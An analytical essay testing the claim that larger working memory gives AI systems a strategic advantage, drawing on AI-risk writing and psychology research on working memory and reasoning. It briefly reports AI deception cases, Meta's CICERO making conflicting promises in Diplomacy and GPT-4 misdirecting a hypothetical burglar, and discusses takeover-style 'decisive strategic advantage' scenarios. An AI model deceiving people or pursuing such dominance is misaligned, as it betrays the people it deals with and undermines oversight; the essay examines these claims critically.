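# Does more working memory give AI systems a strategic advantage?

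## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Working memory is the information that a mind or a system keeps active and manipulates while it does a task. People use it to add two numbers in their heads, follow a long sentence, or think three moves ahead in chess, but they can hold only a few things in it at once. Computers have no such obvious limit. Several writers on the future of AI therefore give larger working memory as one reason to expect machines to out-plan and out-manoeuvre people. Whether they are right depends on how much strategic ability grows with working memory, which could be in proportion, more slowly, or not at all.

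The best-known statement of the claim is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person handles as one unit, such as a familiar area code. He argues that better hardware would give digital minds more working memory, which might let them "intuitively grasp complex relationships that humans can only fumblingly handle via plodding calculation". He also warns that it would be misleading to compare human working memory directly with a computer's RAM, its main memory.

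*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) noted that computers were gaining power mostly by adding parallel processors, which does not always make a single task run faster. A digital mind could use the extra processors to follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision. Kaj Sotala called this "something like a greater working memory equivalent". *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) connected working memory to planning. It drew on the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causal factors and six transitions between states, and who suspected that working memory sets the limit. Sotala reasoned that a system with more working memory might simulate a situation in much more detail and so predict it better.

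The idea is still current. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), includes working memory in a table of digital advantages that grow with computing power. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to lying, arguing that models with more memory are better able to strategize over the long term and to keep a false story consistent.

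The support for that statement is thin. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), *AI Deception*, which collects cases of deception by AI systems. In one, Meta's system CICERO, playing France in the board game Diplomacy, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England to defend it. But none of the survey's cases of strategic deception compares the same system with more and with less memory, and in one of them memory doesn't seem to have mattered. Thilo Hagendorff asked language models which of two rooms they would recommend to a burglar looking for something expensive. GPT-4 sent the burglar to the wrong room 98.33 percent of the time, and less advanced models did so less often. The scenario is only a few sentences long, so lack of memory cannot explain why the weaker models deceived the burglar less often.

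### The sheet-of-paper objection

Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, doubted the argument soon after it appeared. In the discussion under her post *Superintelligence 5* (2014), she considered two accounts of working memory. If it is like a sheet of paper at one's side, people more or less have that already, though it could be better integrated with the mind. If it is something more complicated, in which the mind actively manipulates the ideas it holds, she saw no clear further reason why machines would do much better.

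Using paper as extra memory is slow. Genewein and colleagues note that today's language models can take in several books in seconds, while a person with the same books and a good filing system would need days. The machine's advantage is therefore more in how quickly it can access information than in how much it can hold. This advantage should matter most when time is short, as in a live negotiation, and least when the human side has weeks to prepare.

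The part about juggling is harder to answer, because using the items in memory may take far more computation than storing them. If keeping items in mind means comparing each with every other, five items make 10 pairs and nine make 36, which is manageable. But if the mind has to consider the items in every possible order, five items have 120 orders and nine have 362,880. In that case, a machine a million times faster than a mind that can handle five items could handle only eleven. This is speculation about why human working memory is so small, and a machine need not work the same way. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a machine has a large working memory just because storage is cheap.

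Grace's objection also suggests an experiment. If paper can make up for limited working memory, letting people take notes should close much of the gap between them and a machine. Likewise, an AI system with a modest memory and a good set of files should do about as well as one with a large memory.

### Terms

Working memory capacity is how much a person can keep active in mind at once under distraction. Psychologists study it partly because people who score high on it also tend to score high on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on learned knowledge. This correlation is the main evidence from humans for the idea that more memory brings better reasoning.

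The unit for language models is the token, a piece of text that OpenAI estimates to average about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can consider at once, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* describes the window as a "working memory" for the model. Windows have grown quickly, and Anthropic lists a limit of a million tokens for its flagship models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

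Tokens and chunks are different units, so a context window of a million tokens does not give an AI system a 200,000-fold advantage over a person who can hold five chunks in working memory. A token is a short piece of text, while a single chunk can stand for a whole chess opening or everything one knows about a colleague's temper. Much of the text in a context window is also more like an open book on a desk than a thought held in mind.

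An effect of "memory" could also come from a model's chain of thought or its external memory. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It lets the model work through a problem in stages, and it takes up room in the context window even when the user never sees it. External memory means notes, files or databases outside the window that an agent (a model acting over many steps with the help of tools) can write to and read from. An agent with a small window and tidy notes may well beat one with a large window and no notes, so an experimenter who reports an effect of "memory" has to say whether the window, the chain of thought or the external memory changed.

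A strategic advantage is a better outcome against opponents who pursue their own goals, due to better planning, prediction or concealment. It comes in degrees. A poker player who wins slightly more per hand by remembering how the others bet last week has one. Bostrom's *decisive* strategic advantage is far larger. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, quotes his definition of it as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Sotala adds a *major* strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning ten million or more deaths. Evidence that memory helps at poker is evidence of a strategic advantage in the ordinary sense, but inferring a major or decisive one from it requires many further assumptions.

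### From more memory to a better outcome

The claim depends on three conditions. An increase in nominal memory has to increase usable memory, more usable memory has to improve planning or deception, and better planning or deception has to produce better results against an opponent. Any one of these can fail even if the other two hold.

Nominal memory is the figure on the specification sheet, and increasing it can make little difference. In a thought experiment from Sotala's 2016 paper, adding RAM to a computer that simulates a human brain would not give the simulated person more working memory. Differences between people may come from how well they tell relevant from irrelevant information, which is closer to software than to hardware. Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to promote large context windows, tells its customers that more context "isn't automatically better". The useful measure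 is effective context, the input length up to which a model still performs a given task at a stated level.

There is less evidence than one might expect that more usable memory improves planning. Sotala relies mainly on a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in which the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the rest did at 100 days. Sotala notes that the best participants probably did not consider vastly more factors than the others, and concludes that even a small increase in the number of variables could bring large gains. But it could also be that good forecasters know which factors matter, and that the number they hold at once is secondary. One of Klein's cases, which Sotala retells, fits both readings. A professor predicted the course of Poland's economy after communism fairly well with three variables (inflation,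 unemployment and foreign exchange), while less sophisticated experts named only two and could not run a simulation at all. But the professor's unemployment forecast went wrong because he did not know that the government would be slow to close unproductive plants, and more working memory would not have changed that.

There may also be limits that no amount of memory removes. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher whom Sotala quotes, argues that uncertainty grows as one looks further ahead, until extra computation no longer helps. Sotala accepts this limit but sees no sign that people are close to it. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind discuss another of Lawrence's arguments, which is a bigger problem for the claim. Lawrence argues that people take in and give out information so slowly that they have to form compact, abstract models of the world and of each other, and that a machine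 able to exchange information much faster might never need to form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human text seems to give models some grasp of human abstractions anyway, but they leave open whether that is enough.

The claim that more working memory helps seems more plausible for deception, at least when the deception lasts a long time. Someone who tells different stories to six people over a month has to keep track of who heard what, which isn't necessary for a single lie to a burglar.

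A testable claim must also specify the opponent. In the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another post for the reading group, one reader imagined an AI and a human competing to devise trading strategies, and gave the AI the edge partly because it could keep more things in mind. Another reader replied that the realistic rival is a human working with a narrow AI. Such a team can use the machine's memory, which should reduce the gap but may not close it. The first reader pointed to a chess match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by the older program Rybka, lost 3.5–0.5 to the newer Stockfish.

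A better plan may not be enough without the means to carry it out. Sotala's 2012 paper distinguishes intelligence from "optimization power", an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which also depends on allies and resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more confident, and write in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. They cite the Spanish conquistadors as an example of how much a modest advantage can achieve. Grace's readers had already debated that example. Epidemics killed many of the conquistadors' opponents, and large numbers of local rebels joined the Spanish side, so the example is a poor measure of what superior planning achieves by itself.

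### What "in proportion" means

Economists have a standard measure of how strongly one quantity responds to another, the elasticity. With M for memory and Y for the outcome, and with the numbers 1 and 2 marking the values before and after a change, it is

$$e = \frac{\ln(Y_2/Y_1)}{\ln(M_2/M_1)}$$

Roughly, e is the percentage change in the outcome for a one percent change in memory. Suppose an agent's memory grows from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and its winnings per game rise from $100 to $200. Memory has quadrupled and winnings have doubled, so e = ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. If e were 1, winnings would have grown in proportion to memory, to $400 per game. An e of 0 would mean the extra memory had no effect on winnings, and a negative e would mean it reduced them.

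Elasticities multiply along a chain of effects. Suppose usable memory has an elasticity of 0.7 with respect to nominal memory, planning has the same elasticity with respect to usable memory, and results have the same elasticity with respect to planning. The elasticity of results with respect to nominal memory is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so multiplying memory by ten would multiply results by about 2.2. Separate studies of the three links would each find a fairly strong effect, even though results would grow much less than proportionally with memory.

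An elasticity also depends on the range over which it is measured. Sotala's 2012 paper cites Amdahl's law, which shows this for processors rather than memory. If a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). When f = 0.9, going from one processor to two gives a speed-up of 1.82 and an elasticity of 0.86. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 makes the task less than half a percent faster, and the elasticity falls below 0.01. Memory may or may not follow a similar curve, but applying an elasticity measured on small memories to large ones requires further evidence.

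The measure misleads most when the outcome has a ceiling, as success rates and win rates do, because e then depends heavily on the starting point. An agent that wins half its games can at best double its win rate, so if its memory grows tenfold, e cannot exceed ln 2 / ln 10, or about 0.30. An agent that goes from 5 percent to 50 percent with the same increase in memory has an e of 1.

Counting failures instead of successes can reverse the conclusion. If ten times the memory raises a success rate from 90 to 99 percent, the elasticity of success is only 0.04, but the failure rate falls from 10 to 1 percent, in inverse proportion to memory. One way to avoid this problem is to compare odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which have no upper limit. Here the odds rise from 9 to 99, an elasticity of 1.04.

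Ratings need similar care, because their zero point is arbitrary and percentage differences between them are therefore not meaningful. Grace's reader put Stockfish at 3290 and Rybka at about 3050. The difference is only 8 percent, but on the usual chess scale a 240-point gap means the stronger program should take about four out of every five points.

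## Reading the correlation between working memory and reasoning in people

People's working memory capacity correlates with their fluid intelligence. How much we can infer about machines from this depends on the tasks in the tests and on why the scores are correlated.

### How psychologists measure the two abilities

The most common tests of working memory capacity are complex span tasks, in which people memorize a series of items and do another task between them. *Which "working memory" are we talking about?* (Burgoyne, Frank and Macnamara, 2024) used one called symmetry span. The person judges whether a pattern is symmetrical, then sees a four-by-four grid with one red square and memorizes its position. After two to five rounds, the person recalls the positions of the red squares in order.

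Visual array tasks have no such interruptions. As Conway, Getz and colleagues explain in *Working Memory and Fluid Intelligence*, a screen shows several colored shapes for about a tenth of a second, and about a second later it shows either the same shapes or a set in which one has changed. The person says whether the two displays match. Most people make no mistakes with three shapes or fewer and do worse as the number rises above four. Results like these are one reason to think people can hold about four items at once.

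The usual test of fluid intelligence is Raven's matrices. Each item is a three-by-three grid of patterns with the bottom right one missing, and the person picks the missing pattern from eight options. In an easy item, each row might show a shape containing one line, then two, then three. If the last row starts with a circle containing one line and a circle containing two, the answer is a circle containing three lines. Hard items combine several rules about shape, size and color. The person has to work out which features matter, keep possible rules in mind while testing them, and drop the ones that fail.

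### How strong the correlation is

The best-known figures come from Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal's *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!* (1990), which covers four studies with between 412 and 723 participants each. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* (2014) describes one of their memory tests, alphabet recoding. A computer briefly shows three letters, such as H, N and C, then an instruction such as "Add 4". The answer is L, R, G. The counting is easy, but people have to remember the first result while they work out the others.

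Across the four studies, the correlation between working memory and reasoning was between .80 and .90, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that each ability statistically accounts for 64 to 81 percent of the differences between people in the other. Some of this overlap may come from arithmetic, since being good at it would help on both kinds of test. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* that one of the memory tests asked for A and B given that A = B/2, B = C − 4 and C = 8, while the reasoning tests included arithmetic word problems.

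Later estimates are mostly lower. Hagemann and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 86 samples that found an average correlation of .48 between working memory capacity and intelligence. Two groups of critics thought this was too low. Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway looked only at 14 data sets on fluid intelligence and got .72, and Klaus Oberauer and colleagues reanalyzed the data with different methods and got .85. These correlations correspond to between 23 and 72 percent shared variance.

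Much of the disagreement is over whether to correlate single tests or latent factors. A score on one test reflects the ability being measured, but also luck and skills that only that test requires. A latent factor is a statistical estimate of what several tests have in common, which removes most of the luck and test-specific skill. Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, gave 255 students 24 tests, twice each. On the first attempt, single complex span tasks correlated with Raven's matrices at .30 to .41, while the latent factors for working memory and fluid intelligence correlated at .72.

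The effect of luck can be calculated from a test's reliability, a number from 0 to 1 for how consistently it measures the same people:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

In Robison and colleagues' data, symmetry span had a reliability of .68 and Raven's matrices .75, so the two tests could correlate at no more than about .71 even if they measured the same thing. Their observed correlation was .34, and dividing by .71 gives .48. The rest of the increase, from .48 to .72, comes mainly from removing the influence of skills specific to each test, such as a good memory for positions on a grid. The .72 is the better guide to how the underlying abilities are related, and the .34 to how well a score on one test predicts a score on the other.

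The correlation also depends on time limits. Adam Chuderski, whose work the *Scientific American* article describes, gave 1,377 people several tests of working memory and reasoning. Working memory accounted for all the differences in reasoning among people who had 20 minutes for the reasoning tests, but only 38 percent among those who had an hour. With more time, people can draw diagrams or learn from earlier items, so they depend less on what they can hold in mind. This fits the suggestion that a machine's larger memory should help it most when its human opponents are short of time.

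### Tests that should agree but don't

Much of the research uses another test, the n-back task, in which people watch a sequence of items and report whether each one matches the item n positions earlier. In a three-back task with the letters K, T, B, K, the second K is a match. Neuroscientists like the n-back because it lets them control timing in a brain scanner, and many have assumed it measures the same thing as complex span.

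Burgoyne and colleagues tested how closely two kinds of working memory task, complex span and n-back, are related. They gave three complex span tasks, two three-back tasks and a set of reasoning tests to 1,272 people aged 18 to 39, from five universities and the Cleveland area. The correlation between a single complex span task and a single n-back task averaged .25. The latent factors correlated at .45, so they shared only about 20 percent of their variance. Both factors correlated more strongly with fluid intelligence than with each other, at .66 for complex span and .74 for n-back, and each predicted part of fluid intelligence that the other did not.

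The two n-back tasks had nearly the same format, so their factor may partly measure skill at that format. To reduce this problem, Burgoyne and colleagues added two other tests of updating, the ability to replace old information in memory with new. In one, people had to remember the latest word in each of several categories. With these tests included, the correlation between working memory capacity and updating was .57, still far from 1, although this broader model fitted the data less well. In earlier work, a study of 96 people found a correlation of .96 between complex span and updating, but a meta-analysis of 20 studies found only .20 between complex span and n-back scores. *Evidence for separate backward recall and n-back working memory factors* (Byrne, Gilbert and colleagues, 2024) also found that the n-back and another standard memory test, in which people repeat a list in reverse order,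 reflect separate factors.

A finding about the n-back does not necessarily apply to working memory capacity. This matters for brain-imaging studies and memory training, which often use the n-back, and for any attempt to give the test to language models. The three-back task also predicted reasoning better than complex span tasks did, even though it requires people to keep only three items at a time, fewer than the longer complex span trials do. That counts somewhat against the idea that reasoning depends mainly on how many items a person can hold.

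Visual arrays are not interchangeable with complex span either. In Robison and colleagues' study, the two correlated at only .53 as latent factors. The same study shows how many other abilities are related to fluid intelligence:

| Ability | Correlation with fluid intelligence, first attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory (complex span) | .72 | .71 |
| Short-term memory (visual arrays) | .78 | .71 |
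| Long-term memory | .65 | .64 |
| Processing speed | .75 | .61 |
| Attention control, older tests | .75 | .74 |
| Attention control, newer tests | .84 | .83 |
| Spatial ability | .84 | .87 |

Complex span ranks in the lower half of this list at the first attempt. Anyone who argues from the correlation that more working memory would make a mind smarter could make almost as strong a case for faster processing or a better sense of direction.

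### Why the scores go together

The simplest explanation is that capacity limits reasoning directly. Frischkorn and Oberauer (2020) call this the capacity hypothesis: how well people can maintain information in working memory determines how well they do on intelligence tests. A person who can keep only three rules in mind will tend to fail a matrix problem that involves four. Capacity should therefore matter most on the problems with the most to remember. Oberauer prefers a version in which the limit is on bindings, the temporary links that connect, say, a color to a shape and the shape to a position. The evidence for this version is that tasks such as alphabet recoding predict reasoning as well as complex span tasks do, even though they don't interrupt people who are trying to remember. The capacity explanation best suits the argument about AI, because it implies that a larger memory should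 help with any problem that overflows a smaller one.

Randall Engle and colleagues think the common cause is attention control, the ability to keep a goal in mind, resist distraction and drop what is no longer relevant. In *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, Lee and Engle (2026) argue that complex span tasks predict so much because they largely test attention. If so, the correlation between working memory and reasoning should shrink once researchers adjust for attention control. In one study Lee and Engle review, the correlation fell from .63 to .40, and in another, working memory no longer predicted fluid intelligence.

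An experiment by Michael Bunting, described by Conway, Getz and colleagues, supports the same view. In a complex span task, Bunting used three items in a row from one category, either words or digits, to build up interference from earlier items, and then switched categories on the fourth. The correlation with Raven's matrices rose steadily as interference increased and dropped at the switch. Hagemann and colleagues cite a finding that repeating digits in reverse order is almost twice as closely related to intelligence as repeating them forward, although the number of digits to remember is the same. On this account, a system that got more storage without better control over it would gain little.

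The main objection is that attention control may not be a single ability. In the Stroop test, for instance, people see the word "green" printed in red and must name the ink color. The usual measure of control is how much the mismatch slows them down. Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025), in *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs...*, reanalyzed six data sets with three to eight tasks of this kind. People who did well on one task did not reliably do well on the others, even after accounting for measurement error and for some people favoring speed over accuracy.

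Engle's group has developed newer tests whose scores do correlate with each other, but perhaps because the tests partly measure general speed. In Robison and colleagues' data, the factor for the newer tests correlated with processing speed at .90 on the first attempt. The drop from .63 to .40 came from tests of this type, so speed may explain some of it.

Zach Shipstead, Tyler Harrison and Engle refined the attention account in 2016. They proposed that tests of working memory and of reasoning both draw on maintenance, which keeps relevant information available, and disengagement, which lets go of information that has become irrelevant. Complex span tasks depend more on maintenance, and reasoning depends more on disengagement, because solving a new problem involves discarding many wrong hypotheses. In the n-back task, people with lower fluid intelligence were more likely to mistake an old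 item for a match, such as one from six positions back in a three-back task, and the relationship was stronger for older items.

Burgoyne and colleagues' results fit the disengagement account, since the n-back requires constant disengagement and was the better predictor of reasoning. But they acknowledge that the binding account could also explain the results, because some people may be better at breaking old links. If reasoning depends on disengagement, a larger memory could even be a handicap, because it leaves more outdated material to ignore.

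The correlation also does not require any single common cause. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) defend process overlap theory, the theory that test scores correlate because different tests use some of the same mental processes. They simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 independent abilities, of which 50 were for executive attention and the rest for verbal, spatial or fluid reasoning. Each test item used about 20 of these abilities. Reasoning items relied mostly on executive attention, and verbal and spatial items relied on it less. Scores on all the tests were positively correlated and fitted a model with one general factor, even though the simulation contained no general ability.

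This shows only that overlap could produce such a correlation. The theory predicts that several separate attention processes each contribute to intelligence, but when Conway, Kovacs and colleagues reanalyzed three real data sets, only one kind did. They attribute this result to the methods of the earlier studies. The correlation could also have a combination of causes. In *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together but Not Alone*, Li and Birney (2026) varied both the relations that people had to combine and the demands on their attention, and concluded that the two matter jointly.

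More correlations of this kind are unlikely to settle the question, because several of the explanations predict similar correlations. Settling it requires experiments that change the difficulty of the items, add to the load on people's working memory, or train it.

### Extrapolating beyond the human range

Even if capacity does limit reasoning directly, the human data cover a very small range. In Robison and colleagues' study, the average score on operation span, a complex span task with arithmetic as the interruption, was 36.3. Roughly two-thirds of people scored within one standard deviation, or 9.3 points, of that average. Someone at the top of that range remembered about 1.7 times as much as someone at the bottom, which is less than one doubling. A thousandfold increase in memory is about ten doublings. The relationship could look like a straight line over the human range and flatten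 out, or reverse, soon after it.

A correlation also does not reveal how much reasoning improves with memory, even within the human range. It measures how closely two scores go together, whatever their units. To get an elasticity, one also needs to know how much each score varies relative to its average. For a straight-line relationship, the elasticity at the average is

$$e = r \times \frac{s_Y/\bar{Y}}{s_M/\bar{M}}$$

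where r is the correlation, s the standard deviation and the bar marks an average. Operation span and Raven's matrices correlated at .30, and the average Raven's score was 8.33 with a standard deviation of 3.42, which gives an elasticity of about 0.48. But suppose the test had ten more items, so easy that everyone solved them. The correlation would be the same and nobody would be any smarter, but the average would rise to 18.33 and the elasticity would fall to 0.22. The human correlation therefore can't show whether reasoning grows in proportion to memory or more slowly.

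Other abilities may also limit the gain from more memory. In Conway, Kovacs and colleagues' model, strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. The chance of solving an item is the chance of meeting its demands on attention multiplied by the chance of meeting its demands on, for example, spatial skill. If a person has a 50 percent chance of meeting each, the chance of solving the item is 25 percent. Unlimited improvement in attention would raise that to at most 50 percent. The same limit would apply to memory if it were one of several separate requirements.

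The problem can also limit how much working memory helps. A handful of rules is enough to solve every item in Raven's matrices, so someone who could keep a thousand rules in mind would not need most of that capacity. A war or a hostile takeover involves far more facts than a matrix puzzle, but the correlation in people doesn't show how many of those facts a planner has to consider at once.

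## Testing for cause in people

If a larger working memory makes people better at reasoning, changing how much of it is available should change how well they reason. Psychologists can't simply add memory to a person, so they test this less directly.

### Comparing easy and demanding problems

If the capacity hypothesis is right, working memory capacity should correlate more strongly with success on matrix problems that have more rules. Researchers usually take the number of rules from a 1990 analysis of Raven's matrices by Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell. For example, a matrix might have three rules, one each for shape, line texture and line direction. Each row contains a diamond, a square and a triangle, each with a line through it. One line in each row is dark, one is striped and one is clear, and all the lines in a row point the same way.

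*Working memory capacity and fluid abilities* (Little, Lewandowsky and Craig, 2014) reports that the number of rules explained 57 percent of the variation in how many people solved each problem. Carpenter and colleagues wrote two programs to solve the matrices, one that performed like a median test-taker and one that performed like the best. The better program had better control over its goals and included a type of rule that the other lacked. So even in the model that inspired the capacity hypothesis, storage alone did not explain the difference in performance.

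Most studies have not found the predicted increase, according to the review *Past reflections, present insights* (Đokić, Koso-Drljević and Bilalić, 2025). In one study it covers, 256 students took a visual array test, two complex span tests and half of the Raven's problems. After a correction for differences in the spread of scores, the correlation between visual array capacity and success was .18 on problems with one rule and .16 on problems with four. For complex span, the correlations were .17 and .07. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the trend for complex span was the opposite of the one predicted.

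Đokić and colleagues then ran the test themselves on 543 people, with three complex span tasks. They found no support for the capacity hypothesis, whether they ranked the problems by difficulty or by number of rules. The result was the same in a statistical model that separated the underlying abilities from the quirks of each test.

Researchers can also vary the load in the memory test instead of the reasoning test. Among 754 adults who took the symmetry span test, fluid intelligence correlated at .57 with memory for two squares and at no more than .61 with memory for longer lists. Two squares should fit in anyone's working memory, yet some people lost track of them while judging whether a pattern was symmetrical, and those people tended to be worse at reasoning. This suggests that protecting a few items during other work matters more than storing many.

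Little and colleagues disagreed with the early negative results. They suspected that a single memory test was too crude a measure, and correlated too weakly with reasoning overall for an increase on harder problems to show. They gave 126 people four memory tests and combined the scores, which correlated with Raven's at .56. The combined score correlated more strongly with performance on harder problems and on problems with more rules. When they used only operation span, which correlated with Raven's at .36, the increase was no longer significant. Their explanation was reasonable in 2014, but it is less convincing now that Đokić and colleagues have used three memory tests on more than four times as many people and still found no increase.

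A more basic problem for both sides is that a correlation needs differences between people. If nearly everyone gets a question right, or nearly everyone gets it wrong, few differences are left for memory to explain. Smolen and Chuderski (2015), in *The quadratic relationship between difficulty of intelligence test items and their correlations...*, showed that the way the correlation changes with difficulty therefore depends heavily on which questions a test includes. The correlation will tend to rise in a test that runs from very easy to moderately hard, and fall in one that runs from moderate to very hard. Raven's covers the whole range, so the correlation should rise and then fall, and in their large sample it did.

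Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021), in *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands cannot be used to test...*, reached the same conclusion by simulating people whose reasoning really did depend on capacity. In their simplest version, the chance of solving a problem is

$$P = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(\theta-\beta)}}{1+e^{\alpha(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here θ is the person's ability, β is the number of rules in the problem, α is how sharply success depends on the difference between θ and β, and γ is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 1 in 8 for Raven's. Ability is the sum of capacity and everything else that helps, such as motivation.

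For example, if α is 2 and only capacity matters, raising a person's capacity from two rules to three increases the chance of success from 90 to 98 percent on a one-rule problem, from 56 to 90 percent on a two-rule problem, and from 23 to 56 percent on a three-rule problem. On a four-rule problem, the increase is only from 14 to 23 percent. So even when capacity is the only cause, it can have a smaller effect on the hardest problem than on the two- and three-rule problems.

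Frischkorn and Oberauer ran 12,000 simulations for each of three versions of the capacity hypothesis. Depending on the sample and the version, the correlation with capacity could rise, fall or stay level as problems got harder. It was highest when a problem's demands matched the group's average capacity. So neither the negative studies nor the positive result of Little and colleagues settles whether the capacity hypothesis is true.

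If capacity works as it does in the simulations, extra memory helps most with problems that are just out of reach, and hardly at all with problems that are already easy or still far too hard. Whether a bigger memory gives an AI system an advantage would then depend on how many strategic problems are just out of its reach.

Working memory might also affect reasoning indirectly, through the strategy people choose. Some test-takers work out the missing pattern before they look at the options, while others compare the options and eliminate the wrong ones. People with more working memory tend to work out the answer first. *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* reviews whether this difference in strategy explains the link between working memory and reasoning, and finds mixed evidence.

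### Keeping part of memory busy

A better test is to reduce the available memory of randomly chosen people and see whether their reasoning suffers. Hagemann and colleagues did this with 60 students at Heidelberg, who solved 18 Raven's problems while a metronome beat once a second. One group had to say a random digit on every beat, which is hard because they had to avoid patterns and keep track of which digits they had used. A second group counted repeatedly from 1 to 4, and a third pressed four keys in clockwise order. The control group ignored the metronome.

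Only the random digits hurt reasoning. The counting and key-pressing groups did about as well as the control group. In Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, counting occupies the store for speech and key pressing occupies the store for positions, while random digits occupy the "central executive", which directs attention. The result fits the view that control matters more than storage, but it doesn't show that storage is irrelevant. Although counting to four stops people from silently rehearsing words, it takes up much less of the speech store than remembering a new phone number does.

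To check how strong their manipulation was, Hagemann and colleagues repeated it with 60 other students, who took three memory tests instead of Raven's. The tests were alphabet recoding, computation span (checking equations and remembering the solutions) and letter rotation (judging whether letters are mirror images and remembering which way they point). The table gives the share of variance in scores that the different tasks explained. The average scores are derived from the means, standard deviations and test statistics they report.

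| Test | Variance explained, all four groups | Variance explained, random digits against the rest | Average score with random digits | Average score of the other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 13% | 15% | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| Alphabet recoding | 36% | 30% | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| Computation span | 48% | 23% | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Letter rotation | 32% | 17% | 2.1 | 5.7 |

Hagemann and colleagues conclude that reasoning is much more than working memory, because their manipulation explained 15 percent of the variance in reasoning and about 40 percent in memory. But the 15 percent comes from comparing the random-digits group with the other groups, while the 40 percent comes from comparing all four groups. Comparing all four groups gives 13 percent for reasoning and 32 to 48 percent for memory. Comparing random digits with the other groups gives 15 percent for reasoning and 17 to 30 percent for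 memory. The effect on letter rotation, a memory test, was barely larger than the effect on Raven's, the reasoning test. When they combined the memory tests and compared the two studies directly, the load hurt memory significantly more than reasoning, though the evidence was not overwhelming (p = .029).

The 15 percent figure depends on the design of the experiment, so it doesn't show that working memory accounts for only 15 percent of people's differences in intelligence. If half the students, rather than a quarter, had said random digits, the same drop in scores would have explained about a fifth of the variance. A harder distraction would also have raised the figure.

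Students who had to produce random digits solved about a third fewer Raven's problems than the others and scored 64 to 84 percent lower on the memory tests. If these scores are used to measure memory, the elasticity of reasoning with respect to memory is between 0.2 and 0.4, or between 0.3 and 0.5 after subtracting the problems people would solve by guessing. On these estimates, reasoning fell by a much smaller proportion than memory.

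Even this is a rough estimate, mainly because of how the memory tests are scored. Alphabet recoding has four trials at each length from three letters to seven, and a trial counts only if every letter is right. Someone who can handle five letters would get 12 trials right and someone who can handle three would get 4, so a 40 percent loss of capacity would cut the score by two-thirds. The elasticity could be about twice as high if measured against capacity instead of test score, which would bring the top of the range close to 1.

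Earlier load experiments, which Hagemann and colleagues review, found effects of very different sizes. Producing random digits explained 6 percent of the variance in accuracy in one experiment on logical reasoning and 35 percent in another. Rao and Baddeley had people count backward in twos from a three-digit number while they solved an easier version of Raven's. This had little effect on errors but made people considerably slower. Hagemann and colleagues instead found more errors and no change in speed. They suggest that people can compensate for a busy memory by taking longer on easy problems, but that extra time is not enough on hard ones.

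Their explanation uses a theory in which memories fade unless attention keeps refreshing them. A second task takes time away from refreshing, so more is lost. If this is right, the experiments may have reduced the time available for thinking, which then caused the memory loss. Hagemann and colleagues acknowledge that producing random digits involves many mental operations at once. No one has found a distraction that removes only storage.

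A load can only reduce working memory, which is the more serious limitation for the argument about AI. Suppose a problem has three rules and a person can keep four in mind. Cutting that person's capacity to two will make the problem very hard, but raising it to eight will make no difference. Load experiments show that people need working memory to reason, but they provide little evidence about whether capacity above the normal human level helps, which is the claim made about machines.

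### Training working memory

If training works, it increases working memory, which is the change we want to test. In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that it does work. They used a dual n-back task, in which people tracked a series of spoken letters and the positions of a moving square at the same time. The program raised n when people did well and lowered it when they did badly.

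Participants practiced for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 sessions. They improved more on matrix tests than people who had not trained, and those who trained for more sessions gained more. The difference between the groups explained 7 percent of the variance in intelligence scores. The result was exciting because most psychologists thought adults could not raise their fluid intelligence, and companies soon sold dual n-back programs as brain training.

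In *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, Redick, Shipstead and colleagues found the result weaker than it looked. The headline graph combined four experiments, with as few as seven people in a group. One experiment used Raven's and the other three used a different matrix test, with 10 minutes for 29 problems in two of them and 20 minutes in the third. Only the experiment with 17 sessions clearly showed the groups starting level and then diverging. In two of the four experiments, training had no significant effect on reasoning.

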